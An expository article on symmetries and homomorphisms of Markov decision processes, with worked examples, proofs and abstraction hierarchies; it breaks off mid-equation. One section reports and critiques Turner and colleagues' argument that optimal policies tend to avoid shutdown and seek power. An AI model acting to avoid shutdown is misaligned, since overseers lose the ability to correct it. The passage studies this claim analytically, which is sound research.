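# Environment symmetries and MDP homomorphisms as constraints on predictions about agent behaviour

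## What is a symmetry of an environment?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. A symmetry of that environment is a relabelling of its situations and of the agent's options that leaves the environment working as before. For example, balancing a pole that is falling to the left is the mirror image of balancing one that is falling to the right, so an agent that can do one can do the other by mirroring its actions. Engineers use such symmetries to make learning problems smaller. Since 2019, a second line of work has used relabellings to argue about what capable agents will tend to do across a wide range of goals, including whether they will avoid shutdown. Both lines of work use the term "symmetry", but they allow different relabellings.

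### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a numerical reward and moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. An MDP has five ingredients:

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$$

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ (the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$), a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The transition probabilities together are the environment's dynamics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also uses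 a rewardless MDP, an MDP without a reward function, which allows many possible goals to be considered under the same dynamics.

A policy is a rule for acting. It gives a probability to each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) = 1$$

Such a rule depends only on the current state. Letting it depend on the whole history as well gains nothing, because there is always an optimal policy that uses only the current state (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*).

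There are two common ways to score a policy over an unlimited future. The discounted value of a state adds up all the expected rewards from there on and shrinks each one by a factor of $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that the agent collects $t$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expected value when it follows $\pi$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, is worth 10 in total. The average reward is the expected reward per step in the long run:

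$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{avg}}(s) = \lim_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{H-1} \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big]$$

Delay costs nothing here, and rewards that the agent collects only on the way somewhere wash out. An optimal policy $\pi^{\star}$ does at least as well as every other policy from every state:

$$V^{\pi^{\star}}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

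Several policies may tie for this position. The definition also works with average reward in place of discounted value, though the two criteria can give different policies.

### A mirrored cart and pole

The classic cart-pole problem is an example of an MDP with a symmetry. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a widely used software version, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent must keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with equal force, and earns a reward of 1 at every step. An attempt fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

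van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use this task because its symmetry is so simple. Their reflection flips the sign of all four numbers and swaps the two pushes. Suppose the cart stands half a unit to the right of centre, its pole leans 3 degrees to the right, and the agent pushes right, which drives the cart back under the pole. In the reflected situation the cart stands half a unit to the left, the pole leans 3 degrees to the left, and the agent pushes left. The states that follow are again mirror images of each other. Swapping the pushes is essential. If the agent still pushed right in the reflected state, the cart would slide out from under the pole and the pole would fall faster.

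A permutation relabels the members of a set so that no two end up with the same label. In the cart example, swapping "left" and "right" is a permutation of the two pushes, and changing all the signs is a permutation of the states. A group is a collection of transformations that includes the one that does nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The reflection and the do-nothing transformation form a group of two, because reflecting twice restores the original.

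The orbit of an object is everything that the transformations in a group $G$ turn it into:

$$\mathrm{Orbit}(x) = \{\, g x : g \in G \,\}$$

A state in which the pole leans to the right has an orbit of two states, itself and its mirror image. If the cart is at rest at the centre with the pole vertical, the orbit contains only that state, because reflection leaves it unchanged.

A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output alone, and equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way:

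$$\text{invariant: } f(gx) = f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{equivariant: } f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

The size of the pole's tilt is invariant under the reflection. The rule "push towards the side on which the pole leans" is equivariant, since its push in the mirrored state is the mirrored push. The state with the cart at rest and the pole exactly vertical is its own mirror image, so an equivariant policy must give each push a probability of one half there, even though a policy that always pushed left from that state would do equally well.

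The reflection preserves the rewards too, because the limits on tilt and position are the same on both sides. If the agent received an extra point for every step it spent to the right of centre, the physics would keep its mirror symmetry but the reward function would lose it. If the track were also tilted, the physics would lose it as well. Whether a transformation counts as a symmetry therefore depends on what it has to preserve. The general definition in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) is a transformation that preserves certain properties of a system, and it does not specify which properties.

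### The fork

The cart has infinitely many states, so it is a poor place to count relabellings. A smaller example serves better, and it will return throughout. The fork has five states, named start, L, J, R1 and R2, and two actions, left and right. Every transition is certain:

| State | left leads to | right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | L | J |
| J | R1 | R2 |
| L | L | L |
| R1 | R1 | R1 |
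| R2 | R2 | R2 |

L, R1 and R2 are terminal states, meaning that every action there leads back to the same state. An agent that enters one stays there and receives that state's reward at every step from then on. As in the work of Turner and colleagues, the reward depends only on the agent's current state.

The route to L is one step shorter than the routes to R1 and R2, which affects the discounted return but not the average reward. Suppose L gives a reward of 1 per step and every other state gives 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going left from start has a discounted return of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. If that reward is moved from L to R1, the best possible return is 8.1, because the rewards begin one step later. The best average reward is 1 per step in both cases.

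If we swap the names R1 and R2, left at J leads to R2 and right leads to R1, which disagrees with the table. Swapping the names of the two actions at J as well restores every row. The actions at start must keep their names, because otherwise left would lead from start to J. The relabelling of actions therefore has to vary from state to state. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) allows this in its definition of a symmetry. A definition that allowed only one renaming of actions for all states would miss the symmetry between R1 and R2.

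Swapping L and R1 does not preserve the dynamics of the fork. One action at start leads directly to L, so the swap would require some action at start to lead directly to R1, and none does. Renaming actions cannot help, because it doesn't change which states are one step from start. Of the 120 permutations of the five states, only the identity and the swap of R1 and R2 preserve the dynamics when actions are suitably renamed. All the others move start, J or L, and each of these has a position in the layout that no other state shares.

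### Three kinds of relabelling

Two separate conditions are at work in these examples. Let $g$ be a relabelling that acts on states and also, possibly in a different way in each state, on actions. It may satisfy either condition, both or neither:

$$\text{dynamics: } P(gs' \mid gs, ga) = P(s' \mid s, a) \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } r(gs, ga) = r(s, a)$$

Work on learning with symmetry normally requires both. Van der Pol and colleagues state them as two equations, and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as requirements for a "group-invariant MDP". Treating the requirements separately gives three kinds of relabelling.

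An **MDP automorphism** satisfies both conditions. The reflection of the cart and pole is an automorphism. In the fork, swapping R1 and R2 is an automorphism only if the two states carry the same reward. The idea of symmetry in an MDP goes back at least to *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001), and Ravindran calls the set of all automorphisms of an MDP its "symmetry group".

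A **transition automorphism** must satisfy the condition on dynamics but may change the rewards. Suppose R1 has reward 1 and R2 has reward 0. Swapping them preserves every transition but creates a different task in the same environment, in which the agent does best by ending in R2 instead of R1.

A **state permutation** is any one-to-one relabelling of the states, whether or not it fits the dynamics. Swapping L and R1 is a state permutation but not a symmetry.

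Each step down this list drops a requirement and admits more relabellings. The dropped requirement is easy to overlook, because a state permutation can be applied to a reward function without changing the environment. Swapping the rewards of L and R1, for example, gives a valid reward function on the original dynamics, even though applying the same swap to the dynamics would produce a different environment.

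### Merging situations and counting goals

The older use of symmetry is to merge equivalent situations. Ravindran illustrates it with a square grid whose goal lies on the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Reflecting the grid across that diagonal swaps north with east and south with west. Moving east from one cell then matches moving north from its mirror cell, and both moves bring the agent one step closer to the goal. Merging such pairs gives a smaller grid, and solving it yields a solution to the full one. An MDP homomorphism formalises this merging. It maps one MDP onto another, usually smaller, and preserves rewards and summed transition probabilities. The relabelling relates different situations within one task, and the reward function stays fixed.

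The newer use holds the situation fixed and varies the reward function. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, form its orbit by assigning its rewards to the states in every possible order, and count how many members of the orbit favour one action over another. In the fork, for example, one of the three terminal states gets a reward of 1, every other state gets 0, and policies are scored by average reward. Going left from start is optimal for one of the three placements of the reward, and going right for the other two. Turner and colleagues conclude from general results of this type that optimal policies tend to keep options open and, in many environments, to avoid shutdown.

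Researchers still disagree about what such a count implies for any actual agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own values and not permuted versions of them, so facts about the permuted versions reveal little directly about its behaviour. A defender of the count has to add a reason to think the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other reward functions.

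The count also depends on which permutations are included. To get from the placement that favours left to one that favours right, the reward on L must move to R1 or R2, and neither swap preserves the dynamics of the fork. Turner and colleagues use the term "environmental symmetries" for state permutations that carry one set of the agent's options into another. These permutations need not preserve the environment's transition probabilities, because the proofs move only the rewards and leave the dynamics fixed. This is a much weaker kind of symmetry than the reflection of a cart and pole, where the mirrored situation unfolds as the mirror image of the original.

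## What must a map between environments preserve for optimal behaviour to carry over?

Merging equivalent states helps only if the best behaviour in the smaller environment is still the best when copied back to the original. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this holds if the map preserves the reward of every action and the total probability of moving into each group of merged states. How that probability is divided among the states in a group does not matter, so some useful maps do not come from any symmetry.

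### From automata to decision processes

The idea comes from the theory of finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one input symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol together determine the next state. Each state also produces an output. A machine with fewer states and the same behaviour is easier to build, so Hartmanis and Stearns, in a book of 1966, studied which states an engineer can merge. A suitable map $f$ from the states of one machine onto those of another leaves the outputs unchanged and satisfies

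$$f(\delta(s,\sigma)) = \bar\delta(f(s),\sigma)$$

Here $\delta(s,\sigma)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the machine reads the symbol $\sigma$, and $\bar\delta$ is the corresponding function for the smaller machine. Reading a symbol and then merging states must give the same result as merging the states first.

In a random process, a state may lead to several other states, so the condition has to be about probabilities. Kemeny and Snell had already given such a condition in 1960 for Markov chains, which are random processes without actions. It requires all the states in a group to have the same total probability of moving into each group.

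Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended these ideas to MDPs. They divided the states into blocks so that, for each action, all states in a block earn the same reward and have the same total probability of moving into each block. They showed that a solution of the reduced MDP, whose states are the blocks, yields a solution of the original.

Ravindran and Barto compare two square grids to show where Dean and Givan's method stops working. In one, every cell of the top row is a goal. All the cells in a row are equally far from the goal, and moving north brings each of them one step closer, so the method shrinks the grid to a single column. The other is the grid with its goal on the diagonal, where mirrored cells need different actions. The method cannot merge these cells because it compares the effects of the same action in both states. Joosten (2021),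 in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the method also cannot use the rotations and mirror images of tic-tac-toe or Go, because corresponding moves have different names.

Ravindran and Barto solved this with state-dependent action recoding, which lets the map rename actions differently in each state, as the fork required. Two states can then merge if every action in one has a counterpart in the other, even if the names differ.

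### The definition

Let $M$ be the original MDP and $\bar M$ the smaller one, with the same discount rate. An MDP homomorphism consists of a map $f$ from the states of $M$ onto the states of $\bar M$ and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from the actions available in $s$ onto the actions available in $f(s)$. "Onto" means that nothing in the smaller MDP is left without a counterpart in the original. For all $s$, $a$ and $\bar s$, the maps must satisfy

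$$\bar P(\bar s \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = \bar s} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$\bar r(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s,a)$$

The sum in the first equation runs over all states that merge into $\bar s$. Ravindran and Barto later extended the definition in *SMDP Homomorphisms* to actions that last several time steps, by requiring the probabilities and rewards to match for each possible duration.

Suppose R1 and R2 in the fork have the same reward and L has a different one. Then $f$ can send R1 and R2 to a single state R and leave start, L and J unchanged. Both actions at J lead to R, so $g_J$ can send them to a single action. At start, left and right still lead to different states, so they have to stay separate. If R1 and R2 have different rewards, the reward equation fails and $f$ cannot merge them.

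A solution of the smaller MDP has to be turned back into instructions for the original. Lifting does this. To lift a policy $\bar\pi$, find the image of the current state, look up the probability of each action there, and share it equally among the original actions that map to that action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(g_s(a) \mid f(s))}{\big|\{\, b : g_s(b) = g_s(a) \,\}\big|}$$

In the fork, the smaller MDP has only one action at J, so the lifted policy chooses left and right with probability one half each. The equal split is a convention that makes the lifted policy unique. Any other split of the same total probability would perform equally well.

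### Why optimal values and policies carry over

Let $Q^{\star}(s,a)$ be the best expected discounted return for an agent that starts in $s$ and takes action $a$ first. Ravindran and Barto's central theorem is that a homomorphism preserves this number:

$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = \bar Q^{\star}(f(s), g_s(a))$$

The proof, which follows one by Givan and colleagues for the older method, starts with an agent that cares only about the next few rewards and then extends its horizon step by step. Let $Q_m(s,a)$ be the best expected return if the agent counts the immediate reward and those of the next $m$ steps, and let $V_m(s)$ be the largest value of $Q_m(s,a)$ over the actions in $s$. Then $Q_0(s,a) = r(s,a)$, and for $m \ge 1$

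$$Q_m(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{m-1}(s')$$

For $m = 0$ the theorem is just the reward equation. Now suppose it holds for $m-1$. Every action in $f(s)$ is the image of some action in $s$, so the best action has the same value in both places:

$$V_{m-1}(s) = \max_a \bar Q_{m-1}(f(s), g_s(a)) = \max_{\bar a} \bar Q_{m-1}(f(s), \bar a) = \bar V_{m-1}(f(s))$$

States that merge therefore have the same value at horizon $m-1$, and the terms of the sum over next states can be collected group by group:

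$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_m(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s} \Big[ \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = \bar s} P(s' \mid s,a) \Big] \bar V_{m-1}(\bar s) \\
&= \bar r(f(s), g_s(a)) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s} \bar P(\bar s \mid f(s), g_s(a))\, \bar V_{m-1}(\bar s) \\
&= \bar Q_m(f(s), g_s(a))
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses both equations of the definition. Only the total probability of reaching each group matters, because all members of a group have the same value. The equality holds for every horizon. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the rewards that $Q_m$ leaves out are worth at most $\gamma^{m+1} r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This bound shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, so the equality also holds for $Q^{\star}$.

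It follows that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy. An optimal policy $\bar\pi$ of the smaller MDP gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value of $\bar Q^{\star}$. If the lifted policy ever takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $\bar\pi$ takes $g_s(a)$ in $f(s)$, and therefore

$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = \bar Q^{\star}(f(s), g_s(a)) = \max_{\bar a} \bar Q^{\star}(f(s), \bar a) = \max_b Q^{\star}(s,b)$$

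So the lifted policy takes only the best available actions in the original MDP, which makes it optimal.

The result also holds for average reward if the MDP is finite. With $\gamma = 1$, the same induction shows that the best total reward over any fixed number of steps is equal in the two MDPs. Dividing by the number of steps and letting that number grow shows that the best average reward is equal too. A policy lifted from an optimal one visits the groups of merged states and collects rewards with the same probabilities as the original, so it achieves this best average.

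The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy treats merged states alike, but other optimal policies may not. For example, in the fork with equal rewards on R1 and R2, always going left at J is optimal, even though no policy of the smaller MDP lifts to it under equal sharing.

### Reducing a four-state MDP

Ravindran illustrates the method with an MDP that has four states and two actions. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward:

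| State | Action | to s1 | to s2 | to s3 | to s4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | a2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | a1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s2 | a2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s3 | a1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s3 | a2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s4 | a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s4 | a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent moves from s1 to s2 or s3, and from there it either reaches s4, where it stays, or returns to s1. The better action is a1 in s2 and a2 in s3.

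The algorithm begins by sorting the eight state-action pairs into blocks with equal rewards:

- reward 0.8: (s2, a1) and (s3, a2)
- reward 0.2: (s2, a2) and (s3, a1)
- reward 0: both actions in s1 and both actions in s4

Two states belong to the same group if their actions fall into the same blocks. At this stage s2 and s3 form one group, and s1 and s4 form another.

Next, the algorithm checks whether all the pairs in a block have the same total probability of moving into each group. The blocks with rewards 0.8 and 0.2 pass, because all their pairs lead to the group of s1 and s4 with probability 1. The block with reward 0 fails, because both actions from s1 lead to the group of s2 and s3, whereas s4 only leads back to itself. The algorithm therefore splits this block into the actions of s1 and the actions of s4, which also puts s1 and s4 in separate groups.

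The other blocks now need another check, since the groups have changed. Both pairs with reward 0.8 lead to s4 with probability 0.8 and to s1 with probability 0.2. Both pairs with reward 0.2 have these probabilities the other way round. Every block passes, and the algorithm stops with three states and four state-action pairs:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s1} | only one | {s2, s3} | 0 |
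| {s2, s3} | high | {s4} with probability 0.8, {s1} with 0.2 | 0.8 |
| {s2, s3} | low | {s4} with probability 0.2, {s1} with 0.8 | 0.2 |
| {s4} | only one | {s4} | 0 |

An MDP built from blocks in this way is a quotient MDP. This one is easy to solve. Let $x$ be the value of {s2, s3} at $\gamma = 0.9$ if the agent always chooses "high". A fall back to {s1} costs two steps before the next attempt, so

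$$x = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9^2 \times x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.955$$

Choosing "low" once and "high" afterwards gives about 0.819, so "high" is optimal. The lifted policy takes a1 in s2 and a2 in s3. In s1 and s4 it chooses each action with probability one half.

Dean and Givan's method cannot shrink this MDP. It first separates s2 from s3, because action a1 earns 0.8 in s2 and 0.2 in s3. It then separates s1 from s4, because they lead to different places, so all four states stay separate. Swapping the names a1 and a2 in s3 alone would not change how the environment works, but the method would then merge s2 and s3. It would still keep two actions in every state, leaving six state-action pairs instead of four.

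The splitting procedure separates pairs only when it has to. Suppose two pairs in a block have different total probabilities of moving into some group. Later splits can only divide that group into smaller ones, whose probabilities add up to the same totals. The two pairs must therefore differ on at least one smaller group, and cannot end up in the same block of a valid partition. Since every split is necessary, the procedure ends with the coarsest valid partition. Ravindran proves that its quotient is the smallest homomorphic image of the MDP.

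### Two environments with a common reduction

Bisimulation, a concept from the study of concurrent programs, can compare two MDPs even when neither is a reduction of the other. A stochastic bisimulation between two MDPs with the same actions matches states of one with states of the other so that every state has at least one partner. States linked by a chain of partners form a group, so each group contains states from both MDPs. For each action, partners must earn the same reward and have the same total probability of moving into each group.

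Ravindran shows that such a pairing exists exactly when the two MDPs have a common homomorphic image, provided actions keep their names. If both MDPs map onto the same smaller one, partners are states with the same image. Conversely, if a bisimulation exists, its groups can serve as the states of a smaller MDP that both map onto.

For example, the fork with equal rewards on R1 and R2 has five states. So does a variant in which going left from start leads at random to one of two copies of L, and J leads to a single state R whichever action the agent takes. Neither is a reduction of the other, but both reduce to the same four states (start, L, J and R), so they are bisimilar and start has the same optimal value in both.

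Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* defines MDPs as equivalent if they have a common image, and gives a polynomial-time test for this. The paper is mainly about maps that satisfy the equations only approximately. A tiny change to one probability can destroy exact equivalence.

### Reductions that come from symmetry

An MDP automorphism is a homomorphism from an MDP to itself that merges no states or actions, so the sum in the transition equation has only one term. The automorphisms of an MDP form its automorphism group.

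The four-state MDP has an automorphism that exchanges s2 with s3 and a1 with a2. It must exchange the actions in s1 because a1 leads mostly to s2 and a2 mostly to s3. In s4 both actions do the same thing, so an automorphism can exchange them or not, which gives the group four members. Ravindran lists only two, but the other two do not affect which states merge.

Merging everything in the same orbit always gives a valid reduction. Suppose an automorphism $h$ carries the pair $(s_1,a_1)$ to $(s_2,a_2)$. The two pairs then have the same reward, and for every next state $s'$

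$$P(s' \mid s_1, a_1) = P(h s' \mid s_2, a_2)$$

Since $s'$ and $hs'$ lie in the same orbit, summing the probabilities over an orbit gives the same total for both pairs. Both requirements hold, so the orbits are the states of a quotient MDP. For the four-state example, this is the three-state quotient that the splitting algorithm found. $Q^{\star}$ is therefore also invariant under every automorphism.

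However, a valid reduction need not come from a group. In Ravindran's example, a starting state S leads to A, B or C, and each of these leads to a final state G with a reward of 1. If S leads to A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, all six permutations of the three are automorphisms, but if the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, only the identity is. We can merge A, B and C in both cases and get the same quotient, because merging depends only on the total probability of reaching them from S, which is 1. An automorphism must also preserve the probability of reaching each state.

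An environment with no symmetry can also be reduced by ignoring irrelevant details. Ravindran describes a robot that delivers coffee and can also pick up an umbrella. In this version, the umbrella affects neither the robot's movements nor its rewards, so the map that ignores it is a homomorphism. This map does not come from a symmetry, because the robot can gain an umbrella but never lose one, and swapping "with umbrella" and "without umbrella" would therefore change the dynamics.

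The fork behaves similarly when L, R1 and R2 all have the same reward. They can then merge into one terminal state T, since every action in each of them leads back to T and earns the same reward. Left from start leads to T, and right leads to J and then to T. L and R1 can merge even though no automorphism exchanges them. If their rewards differ, however, they cannot merge, and no symmetry relates the new task to the old one because exchanging L and R1 does not preserve the dynamics.

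### Rewards that differ but lead to the same choices

The reward equation is stricter than optimal behaviour requires. Joosten looks for reductions that appear only after a change to the rewards that leaves the optimal policies as they were, and calls these hidden symmetries. The changes come from a technique called policy-invariant reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 to speed up learning. It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward function with

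$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. This term is the same for every policy and therefore does not change their ranking.

In the fork, let L have a reward of 1 and every other state 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. J, R1 and R2 can merge, because an agent in any of them earns nothing from then on, but L has to stay separate. Setting $\Phi(L) = 10$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere changes the reward in L to $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$, and going left from start then earns $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ immediately. L can now merge with J, R1 and R2, which leaves two states, and going left is still worth 9.

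Joosten applies the idea to a trader who decides each day how much stock to order. The problem originally has no symmetry, but changing the rewards reveals one. The hard part is finding a suitable $\Phi$. In the fork, $\Phi$ was easy to choose because the value of L was already known.

### How hard reductions and symmetries are to find

If a table lists every state and transition, finding the coarsest reduction takes polynomial time. Dean and Givan show that the number of splits grows in proportion to the number of final blocks, and the number of checks grows with the square of that number. Ravindran and Barto warn, however, that the splitting may take as long as solving the original MDP.

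Large problems are rarely given as tables. A factored MDP describes each state by the values of several variables, and 30 yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest reduction from such a description is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It remains NP-hard even if the final blocks have a short description. Ravindran explains that part of the difficulty is determining whether a block contains any states. If a logical formula describes the block, the algorithm must determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

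Finding the automorphism group, even for an MDP in a table, is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, as Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) show in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to the names of their points, and a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other. They had first hoped to adapt the splitting algorithm, which can test whether two pairs belong together by comparing total probabilities, without needing the final map. But checking for a symmetry requires comparing individual next states, and the algorithm would already need the symmetry to determine which ones to compare.

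An MDP can be represented as a graph with one point for each state and one for each state-action pair, where the pairs are coloured by their rewards. Arrows run from each state to its own pairs, and from each pair to its possible next states, with each arrow to a next state labelled with its probability. The MDP's automorphisms are exactly the permutations of the points that preserve colours, arrows and labels. Standard techniques turn this into an ordinary graph by replacing the colours and labels with small patterns of extra points.

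The other direction is simpler, because any connected graph can be turned into an MDP. Each point becomes a state, each line from a point becomes an action that moves along it with certainty, and all rewards are equal. The symmetries of this MDP give the symmetries of the graph. Two connected graphs have the same structure exactly when the MDP built from both together has a symmetry that exchanges them.

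Narayanamurthy and Ravindran's procedure builds a different graph, sorting each transition's probabilities and rewards separately. As printed, it would wrongly abort on the four-state MDP. In s2, the action with the higher reward has the lower probability of leading to s1, so the two orderings conflict. The graph with a point for each state-action pair avoids this conflict because it keeps every reward attached to its action, so the hardness result still holds.

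They tested their method with NAutY, a program that finds the symmetries of graphs. On square grids with goals in two opposite corners, it found all four symmetries. The search took almost half the time that the smaller MDP saved, but they could still solve grids twice as large in the same time.

They also tried a simplified game of football on a grid, in which an attacker tries to carry the ball past a defender who moves at random. The program found that the game was not symmetric about the line through the middle of the goal, although it looks symmetric. Whenever the attacker runs into the defender, the players return to fixed starting positions, and this arrangement is not its own mirror image. The symmetry appeared once the researchers changed the rule so that play restarts from either the original arrangement or its mirror image, with equal probability. The program then also found symmetries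 they had not thought of, because running into the wall at the edge of the field has the same effect as standing still.

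## How much do coarser or only approximate maps still tell us?

A homomorphism usually preserves more than is needed to predict behaviour. Knowing the best action in each state may be enough to predict what an optimal agent does, and states with the same best action can differ in everything else. A weaker requirement allows more states to be merged but supports fewer predictions. Another way to relax the definition is to let rewards and transition probabilities match only approximately. How much this weakens the predictions depends heavily on the discount rate.

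### Five levels of abstraction

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the known ways of merging states into five types. All five keep the names of the actions, so mirror-image states that need different actions usually stay apart. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, lists them from the strictest to the loosest:

| Type | Two states may merge if they agree on | What the merged states still determine |
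|---|---|---|
| model | rewards and total probabilities of moving into each group | the values of all policies |
| all action values | the value of each action under every policy | the values of all policies |
| optimal action values | $Q^{\star}(s,a)$ for every action | the optimal value of every action |
| best action and value | an optimal action and its value | an optimal action and the optimal value |
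| best action | an optimal action | an optimal action, if someone has already found it |

Every abstraction of one type also belongs to the types below it, provided that "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike. Otherwise, a policy could act differently in two merged states reached later, which would give different values to states with matching rewards and transitions.

The fork can separate most of these types. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, let start and L pay 0.9 per step, let R1 pay 1, and let J and R2 pay nothing:

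| State | Reward | $Q^{\star}$ of left | $Q^{\star}$ of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| L | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| J | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| R1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model type cannot merge any of these states. The second type cannot either, because a policy that goes right at J makes going right from start worth only 0.9, while L is worth 9 under every policy. The third type merges start with L. The fourth adds J, where left is also optimal and worth 9. The fifth merges all five states, since left is an optimal action everywhere. With different rewards, the second type can merge states that the model type cannot. If the reward is 10 at J, 1 at L and 0 at R1 and R2, then J and L are both worth 10 under every policy, but their rewards differ.

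Walsh, Li and Littman proved that an optimal policy for the merged states is also optimal in the original MDP under the first four types of abstraction, but may not be under the fifth. They restate this result in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

They also consider Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and updates it after every step, using the reward and the estimates for the next state. With the first three types, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. With the fourth, the estimates may never converge, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. With the fifth, Q-learning can converge to a suboptimal policy.

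The fourth type is therefore the coarsest that is safe for planning, and it can be much coarser than the third. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid world with two useless extra variables, a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. The agent incurs a penalty for changing either one, and the penalty for changing the colour is larger for some colours than for others. The third type can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the value of the recolouring action depends on it. The fourth type can drop both, because recolouring is never the best action.

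### A shared best action is not enough

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example of how the fifth type fails. An episode lasts two steps, without discounting, and there are two actions, *a* and *b*. At the first step, *a* gives no reward and leads to a rich state, while *b* gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state. In the rich state, both actions give 3. In the poor state, *a* gives 0 and *b* gives 1. The best plan begins with *a*, for a total of 3, while beginning with *b* gives at most 2.

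Action *b* is optimal in both the rich and the poor state, so the fifth type merges them. A learner that sees only the merged state cannot tell where its first action has led. Let $v$ be its estimate of what the merged state is worth. It then values the two opening actions at

$$Q(a) = 0 + v, \qquad Q(b) = 1 + v$$

and prefers *b* whatever $v$ is.

An agent that sees only the merged states can still follow the optimal policy, which is *a* first and *b* second. But its estimate of the first action's value goes wrong, because the rich and poor states are worth 3 and 1 and the merged state has only one value. The fourth type would keep the two states separate because their values differ. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search policies directly, without estimating values, may still work with the fifth type.

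### How small mismatches add up

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004) that exact matching is fragile in practice, because a model's probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates. It makes more sense to ask how much the values can differ when the match is imperfect.

Take the maps $f$ and $g_s$ from the definition of a homomorphism, and write $P(\bar s \mid s,a)$ for the total probability of moving from $s$ into the group $\bar s$. Suppose that the two equations hold only up to small errors:

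$$|r(s,a) - \bar r(f(s), g_s(a))| \le \varepsilon_r$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\bar s} \big| P(\bar s \mid s,a) - \bar P(\bar s \mid f(s), g_s(a)) \big| \le \varepsilon_p$$

The left side of the second line is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $Q^{\star}(s,a)$ and $\bar Q^{\star}(f(s), g_s(a))$ over all states and actions. The difference for any one pair has three parts:

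$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\star}(s,a) - \bar Q^{\star}(f(s), g_s(a)) ={}& \big[r(s,a) - \bar r(f(s), g_s(a))\big] \\
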